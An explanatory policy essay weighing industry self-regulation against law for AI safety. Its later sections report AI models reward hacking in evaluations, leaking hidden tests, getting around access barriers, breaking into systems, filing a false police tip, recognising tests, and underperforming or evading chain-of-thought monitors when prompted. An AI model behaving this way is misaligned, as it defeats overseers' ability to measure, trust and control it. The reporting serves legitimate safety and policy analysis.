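# Can the AI industry's own experts protect against AI risks? The case for and against relying on them

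## What does it mean to rely on the industry's own experts?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that make them, so much of the public's protection against serious AI harm depends on what those people decide to do. Under the industry-led approach to AI safety, AI companies choose, design and carry out safety measures themselves, with no legal duty to do so. Its defenders argue that experts can act proactively, meaning that they predict harm and act before it occurs, and that this protects the public well enough. Few people deny that such measures help, but people disagree about whether they are enough without binding rules.

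The serious risks fall into three groups. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do harm, as when a novice seeks laboratory instructions for a biological weapon or a criminal group seeks code for breaking into computers. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It can end in loss of control, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Accidents are ordinary malfunctions, such as a chatbot giving false medical advice or an agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) deleting the wrong files.

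The evidence for these risks is uneven and has changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that criminals and state-associated groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, but judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By September, the UN's panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, had examined a break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer and concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control.

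### Four kinds of industry-led measure, and the law

"Industry-led" can refer to four different things, which tie a company's hands to very different degrees.

Of the ways to rely on the industry's experts, safety research commits companies to the least. Companies pay staff to learn how models fail and how to prevent it. These researchers attack their own models (known as red-teaming), build filters for dangerous requests and answers, and look for ways to monitor a model while it works. This produces knowledge and tools but doesn't commit anyone to using them, so a company can publish a good paper on a safeguard and still sell a product that lacks it.

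A company's own policy goes further, usually as a frontier safety framework, a published document that lists dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most rely on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company tightens its security and restricts use of the model. The responses vary widely. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta's highest risk level meant stopping development, while Nvidia's meant a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. These policies have had some effect, since several developers added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. But the same company sets the threshold,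 runs the test and interprets the result, and it can rewrite the policy later.

A joint promise is a public, voluntary commitment that several companies make on the same terms, and it carries no legal penalty of its own if a company breaks it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. In September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Governments sometimes join too. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* covers a French-led declaration on sharing warnings of serious incidents, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed alongside several states. Florian Martin-Bariteau,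 who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text but expected the declaration to fail unless regulators followed it up. Unlike a company's private policy, a joint promise gives some assurance that rivals have accepted the same constraints, and it lets outsiders see which companies have not signed.

The fourth kind is an outside check that the company invites. A company lets independent testers try a model before release, or takes in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. These outsiders may find what the staff missed or preferred not to see, but their access depends on the company's consent. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, draws a parallel with social media in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Social media platforms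 opened data to researchers and later closed it. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, and in 2023, Twitter ended free academic access to its data.

A legal duty differs from all four because the company cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient. It also applies to companies that never signed anything, and a public authority can punish a breach. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, and California's SB 53, a law on transparency for frontier models, both impose some such duties. But Belli points out that both rely mainly on self-assessment. The company still picks the test, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes the result without confirmation from a third party. The same experts therefore do much of the work the law requires, but in practice a public authority can insist that they do it.

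For the same reason, the dispute is not simply between companies and their critics. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments before training, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, and embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic had already taken many of these steps voluntarily. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, adds that he still wanted a law because he argued that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but small ones cannot. A company's support for regulation may be sincere and still serve its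 interests, so the proposal has to be judged on its merits.

### The exchange of 2014

The disagreement is older than any of these measures. On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They argued that the creation of AI might be the biggest event in human history and also the last, and that experts were not doing everything possible to secure a good outcome. If an advanced alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would just tell it to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on, yet this was roughly how people were treating AI. They found little serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes.

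A University of Cambridge notice (2014) lists Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four, so they had a stake in their claim about who was doing the research. That is a reason to check the claim, but it does not make it false.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist then working at Google, took the hopeful side in *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, a TIME essay dated 19 December 2014. He was responding to warnings that Hawking and Elon Musk had given that year. His main precedent was biotechnology. Scientists had drawn up safety guidelines for genetic engineering at the 1975 Asilomar conference and, in his view, had kept the field safe since. He expected AI to reach human level in 2029, earlier than most of his colleagues did, but thought this still left time to work out standards. He said universities and companies had already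 begun that work.

Hawking and his co-authors complained about a lack of effort and called for more research. That complaint is much weaker now that the large AI companies employ safety researchers and publish safety policies, but Russell has not been reassured. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he compared the companies' pursuit of superintelligence, AI beyond human level, to Russian roulette. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, he asked AI developers how people could keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. He now objects that the experts do not have an answer, however hard they work.

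### Two senses of "adequate"

Whether the experts' work is adequate depends partly on what "adequate" means. In the strict sense, adequate protection reduces a risk to a level that the people exposed to it could reasonably accept. In a looser sense, it only has to be better than the available alternatives. A ferry with lifeboats for half its passengers is adequate in the looser sense if the only other ferry has none, but few passengers would call it safe.

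People who argue about AI often confuse whether company experts are the best protection available with whether that protection is enough. Someone who expects any law to be slow and clumsy may conclude that company experts are the best protection available. Even if that is right, the remaining risk can still be far too high. The reverse mistake is to infer that a law would leave less risk because industry measures leave a lot, which needs a separate argument.

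Some companies use another standard, which Bengio and colleagues describe as marginal risk. It measures how much a new model adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. A model can pass this test because that danger is already high. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can also pass while the total danger grows.

The strict sense requires someone to say how much risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical thresholds, but frontier safety frameworks typically do not, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. The figures people cite are personal guesses. AP quotes Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which covers the whole future of AI and doesn't measure any company's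 safeguards. Still, most of the people who would bear that risk had no part in the decision to take it.

### The five conditions

Company experts need five things to provide adequate protection without a law to back them: foresight, remedy, adoption, coverage and detection. The fire risk from a tenant charging an electric bicycle's battery in the hallway of a block of flats helps to explain them.

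*Foresight* means that experts see the danger in time. The tenant has to know before the fire that a damaged battery can burn. This is difficult in AI because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Tests before release are also an imperfect guide, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

*Remedy* means that the experts find something that works. The tenant might buy a fireproof bag for the battery and find that flames go through it. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on AI safeguards were succeeding less often than before but still at a relatively high rate, and that users could sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing the request or splitting it into smaller steps. The UN's panel left open the harder question of whether a safeguard designed today will hold against a misaligned agent that can understand it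 and plan around it.

*Adoption* means that the company uses the remedy even though it takes money or time. A tenant who buys a good charger instead of a bad one pays the whole difference in price, but much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Economists call the harm that a decision inflicts on others an external cost, and people tend to spend too little on preventing it. Similarly, a company that delays a model loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while the victims of an attack with that model could be anywhere. Companies do sometimes accept such losses. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

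*Coverage* means that every company able to cause the harm does the same. If nineteen households buy the good charger and the twentieth does not, the building can still burn down. How much this matters depends on the risk. A business that buys a reliable chatbot gets most of the benefit regardless of what other developers do. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, and will look for it. Open-weight models, which are trained models that anyone can download, make coverage even harder because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies.

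*Detection* means that someone able to act notices when one of the other conditions fails. A caretaker who finds the bad charger and is allowed to unplug it meets this condition, but a neighbour who smells burning and can't raise the alarm does not. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks. The UN's panel wrote in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

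An example with invented numbers illustrates how much protection depends on detection. Suppose that foresight, remedy, adoption and coverage each hold nine times in ten, independently of one another. All four then hold about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If someone also catches nine in ten of the remaining failures before they do harm, protection succeeds about 97% of the time. That rate might be acceptable for wrong answers from a chatbot, but hardly for a pandemic. The calculation also assumes that detection works equally well regardless of what else has gone wrong. That assumption is doubtful when a company monitors itself, because a deadline that leads it to skip a safeguard also gives it a reason not to look closely at the result.

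## Why might expert effort be enough?

Some defenders of the industry-led approach are safety researchers who expect to foresee dangers. Others distrust laws that legislators write before they understand the technology, and a few want binding rules later. They offer five main arguments, each of which supports only some of the five conditions.

### Problems appear early and researchers fix them

Rohin Shah made this argument in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further effort from those already worried about humanity's long-term future. The estimate covered only AI systems that pursue goals people do not share, not misuse.

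Shah reasoned that AI improves gradually, so weaker systems come before any that could cause extinction. He expected people to survive the weaker systems' failures, and researchers to learn from them and repair the cause rather than patch the symptom and release the system again. He gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed once people noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and he thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm.

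Most of Shah's optimism depended on the first step, that AI progress would be gradual. He put the chance of disaster at about 70%, perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. For the total risk to be 10%, the chance of such a jump could be at most about one in seven (0.10 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.14), even if gradual progress carried no risk. He stressed that his numbers were rough, so the calculation only illustrates how much depends on progress being gradual.

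If Shah is right, experts will usually foresee problems and know how to fix them. They will also adopt those fixes, provided that they do address the underlying causes of problems. But a fix at one company doesn't make a careless rival safer, so the argument doesn't show that experts will protect against risks from every company.

It also works only if the early failures are visible, small and correctable. An AI system that hid its aims until it could achieve them would show no such failures. Shah said he would be very surprised if deception led to extinction without anyone having caught an AI system deceiving people earlier. When his interviewer asked whether developers might mistake deception for an ordinary error, he thought it unlikely but admitted that he had no particular argument against it.

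Experts need small failures to learn from, which is a problem with the gravest risks. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford recalls the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. The state then passed its first dam safety law. Wildeford points out that if the dam had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to write one. Developers also have to fix a fault in time, and the fix has to still work on the next, more capable system.

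Shah has since kept his conclusion but qualified it. He now leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). In December 2025 he said on the podcast of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that he still knew of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment would happen by default, and that he still expected to see many of the problems in advance. But he said that safety methods must keep working when AI systems become powerful enough to take over, and that a system might behave well until that point. He gave little weight to the good behaviour of current models because they are not yet hard for people to oversee.

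Another of his concessions bears directly on the 2019 argument. He expects capabilities to grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, but thinks a model's tendency to misbehave could change sharply, because small changes late in training can have large effects. One model's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that the next will behave well.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as first author, recommends that developers mostly "observe and mitigate" many risks, which means watching for problems and dealing with them as they arise. It calls this approach insufficient for harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity, where developers must take precautions beforehand. Early repairs are therefore a good reason to expect fewer chatbot errors, but a much weaker reason to expect protection from a catastrophe.

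### Engineers build safety in

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that engineers develop AI in steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with other technology. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared AI with the jet engine, which engineers made reliable over decades. Both men assume that engineers don't consider a product to be working unless it is safe, and that AI is similar enough to older machines for the same habits to work.

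Some evidence suggests that expert effort might be enough. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, a 2023 interview, Shah gives three observations that made him a little more optimistic, one of which is that planes don't crash. He has also pointed out that DeepMind had an AGI safety team well before he joined, although nobody forced it to spend the money. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in September 2026 that the company was rapidly increasing the share of its work devoted to alignment, because people need agents they can trust. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes Wang as saying that alignment could be "the gating factor for scaling", which means that Meta might hold back larger models until it could align them. This is a statement of intent, but it shows that at least one company treats alignment as part of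 the product.

A strong engineering culture helps people develop remedies and get them adopted. Engineers look for safeguards without waiting for an order, and they don't consider a product finished until it has them. But a structural engineer can calculate why a bridge stands, whereas frontier AI developers train a model on data and then have to find out what it can do.

AI companies also have to balance safety against everything else a model must do. Shah explained in a 2025 interview that Gemini, Google's main AI model, has a single set of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, which must meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running quickly and speaking several languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarises the bottleneck at DeepMind as implementation rather than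 ideas. Shah said the company cares about safety but can make only a few safety improvements at a time, and he advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. His team gives advice, which Google's chief executive can overrule. A company may therefore take some time to use a remedy that already exists.

The safety record of modern planes also can't show that engineering culture would have been enough alone, because planes are safe under a system that combines that culture with law. Wildeford notes that airlines first adopted safety practices voluntarily and that those practices later became the basis for federal regulation. Good engineering at one company also doesn't give anyone a way to find and stop bad engineering at another.

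### Misbehaving products cost companies money

Companies also have a financial reason to make their models behave. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, argued this on X in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. He wrote that "the market already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways", The Tribune reports. He thought it was good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some raw power for reliability, whether or not they called this alignment.

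The argument is that a company that neglects safety loses customers, staff and value. If its AI agent deletes a business's files, that business will look for another supplier. Investors will pay less for a company they expect to lose customers. Researchers can also leave an employer they distrust, and sometimes do so in public. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, warned on 8 September 2026 that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within a week both companies' chief executives were calling for slower development, although that does not prove he changed their minds.

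Staff have less power when they stay. In an AP report published by KSL in October 2026, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and complained that fear and unclear rules were holding back AI safety work. OpenAI said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, employees may not be able to restrain a company that can fire them.

Commercial pressure mainly supports adoption. It also improves coverage more than an engineering culture can, because it affects every company that sells to the same customers. Customers provide some detection by complaining about faults. But they usually punish a company only after its product has failed, so commercial pressure does little for foresight.

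The pressure weakens when the harm falls on outsiders, as most of the damage from a cyberattack does. Someone who buys an unreliable chatbot can stop paying for it, but the victim of a cyberattack may never have been a customer. If nobody traces the attack to a particular model, the model's developer loses nothing. Some customers, such as criminals, prefer weak safeguards.

Shah's partial answer in 2019 was that companies would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. But a chief executive who weighs only their own life against a large fortune may accept a risk that billions of other people would refuse. The answer also doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes, which a company's leaders would probably survive.

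Sacks argues instead that companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, explains that he wants to discipline the companies through liability rather than requiring them to get approval. She adds that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim need not prove negligence.

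Liability makes companies pay for some harm to outsiders, but courts impose it whether or not a company agrees, so even the best version of the commercial argument relies on law. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the damage from an attack or a pandemic would already bankrupt the company, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to prevent something ten times worse.

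### Experts know more, and law is slow

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, and others have argued that "soft law" suits fast-moving technologies better than legislation does. Soft law is guidance without legal force, such as technical standards and codes of conduct. They assume that the knowledge needed to write rules is mostly inside the companies, and that it goes out of date faster than legislators can change a statute.

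Shah said in the 80,000 Hours interview that two or three years earlier, many people in AI safety had wanted developers to train models on more writing about alignment, so that the models could help with the research. By late 2025, he thought opinion had moved to almost the opposite. Such writing might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI, and a misaligned model could use what it learned about safeguards to evade them. An early law requiring companies to include this material would have mandated a practice that many experts now consider harmful.

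Rules can also cause harmful delays. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, the American law on environmental reviews. Full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years, and they have held up clean energy projects that would have helped the environment.

These are strong reasons to expect people who work with the models every day to foresee risks and devise remedies better than a legislature would. But they don't show that companies will adopt those remedies, because an expert may know exactly which safeguard a model needs and still work for a company that would rather release the model sooner without it.

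Shah himself, however, wants independent auditors who have enough access and time to learn the details, and who don't share the biases of people inside the companies. When Wiblin compared this with central banks, whose experts are in constant contact with the banks they supervise, Shah said that was almost exactly the model he wanted. The need for expertise is therefore an argument against detailed rules that legislators fix in advance, but not against oversight by people who understand the technology.

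Companies are also partly responsible for outsiders' ignorance, since they decide what to share. Some secrecy is reasonable. Shah worries, for instance, that outside evaluators could leak dangerous information from tests involving weapons of mass destruction. But a company that keeps its ordinary safety practices secret can't fairly argue that outsiders know too little to judge them.

The speed of AI development can support either side. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". But he also said that self-policing gave companies a lot of freedom and was "no substitute for hard law". Companies that release models at that pace may struggle to keep even their own guidance up to date.

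### Voluntary practice comes before law

Wildeford wrote his essay during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, as companies were publishing new safety frameworks. He defends voluntary commitments as an early stage in making good law. A company first writes its own policy. Governments and companies then agree on broader goals, as they did at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Measures that prove workable become standard industry practice, and legislators can eventually require them. This lets companies learn which safeguards work, and what they cost, before everyone has to use them.

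A voluntary practice can gain some legal weight even before that. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. Suppose most developers test whether their models could help someone make or use biological weapons, and one does not. If its model contributes to an attack, the victims can cite the other developers' tests as evidence of what reasonable care required.

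Existing laws also apply to companies and users in the meantime. Wildeford describes a political consultant who used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. The Federal Communications Commission relied on a 1991 law against unsolicited robocalls. The consultant faced a $6 million fine, and the company that transmitted the calls faced a fine of $1 million. Regulators can therefore use old laws to punish new forms of misuse, although Wildeford concedes that enforcing them and containing the damage are harder.

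Of the five conditions, this sequence helps most with remedy, because companies try out safeguards in practice. It also helps with adoption, since a company that breaks a public promise risks public anger and stricter regulation. Wildeford adds that this threat works only if governments and the public pay attention, so he assumes detection, which the sequence itself does not provide. Coverage is incomplete until a law binds the companies that never volunteered.

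How much legislators can learn from the trial also depends on the quality of the measurements. If companies alone judge whether their safeguards worked, legislators learn what the companies claim, which may differ from what happened.

Wildeford's own main doubt is about time. Aviation had decades to turn voluntary practice into law, but he notes that AI regularly goes from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task within two or three years. He also expects competition to tempt companies to drop their commitments. His essay is a good defence of starting with voluntary measures, but for these reasons he calls them a beginning and says stronger ones will soon be necessary.

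### The case for self-policing in 2026

The Trump administration has combined several of these arguments. After the White House Accord was signed in September 2026, the president told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He regards rapid AI development as key to beating China, and had already cancelled requirements for developers to share safety test results with the federal government. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Accord's text allows that it may make sense "over time" to turn the companies' steps into law, which is close to Wildeford's sequence.

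Sacks supplied much of the reasoning. He told CBS News that AI companies had the first responsibility for making their products safe, and that the risks could be managed. He said a company that could not control what it was building should not build it. In his September post he argued that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, so OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down on their own if they thought the danger warranted it. He wrote this about two weeks before the Accord, but his reasoning favours a voluntary agreement that companies can make now over a treaty that may never come. He doesn't oppose every law. In June he told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that one federal rulebook would be better than a patchwork of state rules.

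AP found many AI founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October enthusiastic about the government's light-touch policy, which they expected to bring higher profits to companies that build AI for defence and security. One speaker pointed to $13.5 billion of planned American defence spending on autonomous systems and AI. They may be right about the profits, but higher profits would not show that the policy is safe.

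The administration's case is strongest if "adequate" is meant in the looser sense. A voluntary agreement can begin at once, and companies can revise it without waiting for Congress. But coverage is a clear weakness. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. Chinese developers are also outside the agreement, though an American law would not bind companies that operate only in China either. Competition with China is therefore a reason to avoid harmful delays, but it does not show that promises would protect Americans better than a law with the same content.

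The most serious objection concerns adoption. A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies argues in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire) that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities. Unless those incentives already favour enough safety, in which case the Accord is hardly needed, a promise with no penalty for breaking it may not change much.

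The White House has not always treated safety as optional. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notification and remediation were "not optional" but "a critical national security obligation". But it did not directly answer AP's questions about how it would monitor companies' compliance with the Accord.

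## Were today's problems foreseen, and did foresight prevent them?

If experts can foresee AI's problems and fix them in time, the past ten years should show it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways machine-learning systems might cause accidents. The six researchers who wrote it worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Their list is therefore a fair sample of what the industry's experts could foresee at the time.

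### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The researchers illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot finds a way to score well without cleaning the office.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones, and people don't have time to rule on every object.
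- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and comes to favour whatever earned the most. Reward hacking occurs when the system earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make new messes. The researchers also imagined a designer who notices that the robot usually cleans more when it uses more bleach. If the designer then rewards bleach use, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good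 measure once it becomes a target.

AI agents were already exploiting bugs to win video games, so part of this was observation. The prediction was that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, because more complex systems have more loopholes.

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten preliminary remedies but admitted that a full solution seemed very difficult. Designers could combine several rewards, so that a single trick was unlikely to satisfy them all, or seal the agent off from the software that computes its score. They could also plant a deliberate weakness, called a trip wire, that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, and stop any agent that exploited it. But the researchers warned that a capable enough agent might recognize the trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm.

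### Reward hacking in 2026

Ten years later, reward hacking was bad enough to spoil an important safety measurement. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

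Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's normal practice, gave about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

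This is close to what the 2016 paper described, and it makes problems harder to foresee as well as to fix. Frontier safety frameworks tie precautions to what a model can do, and here the estimate of that changed more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule. METR still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

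METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had monitored the model's use inside the company, told METR about incidents and avoided training the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. METR thought this made OpenAI more likely to catch more dangerous tendencies too. But METR said it could worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

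### The next model cheated less

In September, OpenAI released Astra, a model that did misbehave less. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with Sol on several new tests, one of which is almost exactly the trip wire of 2016. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text, and planted a second string in the software that runs the exercise. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted string in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts.

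OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July while working on similar problems. It says it penalised Astra for cheating on other tasks but did not train it on planted strings of this kind, so the result suggests that the effect of those penalties carried over to this test.

Astra also did better than Sol on other tests. When a simulated workplace put up a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote that test after it finished training Astra. It also gave the models tasks in email, browsing and sales software, where a careless agent could delete data or buy something without permission. Sol caused unintended harm 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. Destructive actions fell from 2.9% with Sol to zero with Astra, which is progress on the kind of side effect that the 2016 paper illustrated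 with a vase.

These large, rapid improvements support the view that developers learn from visible failures. However, OpenAI was measuring its own product, and it cautions that the zero result in the trip-wire test is limited evidence about other tasks.

One of the favourable results is weaker than it looks. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning, and it also found that Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating there. Some of the fall in flags may therefore be due to Astra revealing less in its reasoning rather than behaving better.

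### Models that recognise tests

Every result of this kind assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included two researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

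The researchers calculated how reliably these scores ranked tests above real use. Their measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every test scores higher than every record of real use. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest model did best.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while it works. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from the requests a company receives.

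However, models also raise the question unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test about 20% of the time early in its training and 80% later. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. In the version on OpenAI's alignment blog, they write that o3 and newer OpenAI models reasoned more about grading and oversight as reinforcement learning made them more capable. The increase appeared in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. This suggests that ordinary training for better performance can make safety tests less reliable.

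Counting how often a model mentions tests doesn't solve the problem. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found such mentions in 16% of samples from Sol, compared with 43% from a version of the earlier GPT-5.5. Sol may suspect tests less often, or just mention its suspicions less often.

Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish each safety test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. Readers would then know how far to trust a good score, but the test would be no harder to recognise.

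Tests can also fail because nobody included the right situation. After its models caused several security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviours, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. These tests should help with the next model, but they came too late to prevent the incidents.

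### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can look at more than a model's behaviour. Frontier models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read those steps for signs of cheating. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several of his colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this check valuable but "fragile".

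About a year later, the check had become weaker in OpenAI's best model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is also better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, scoring 60.9% to Sol's 16.1%, according to Forkast. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

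OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. It also stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do when instructed rather than what it tends to do. Still, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

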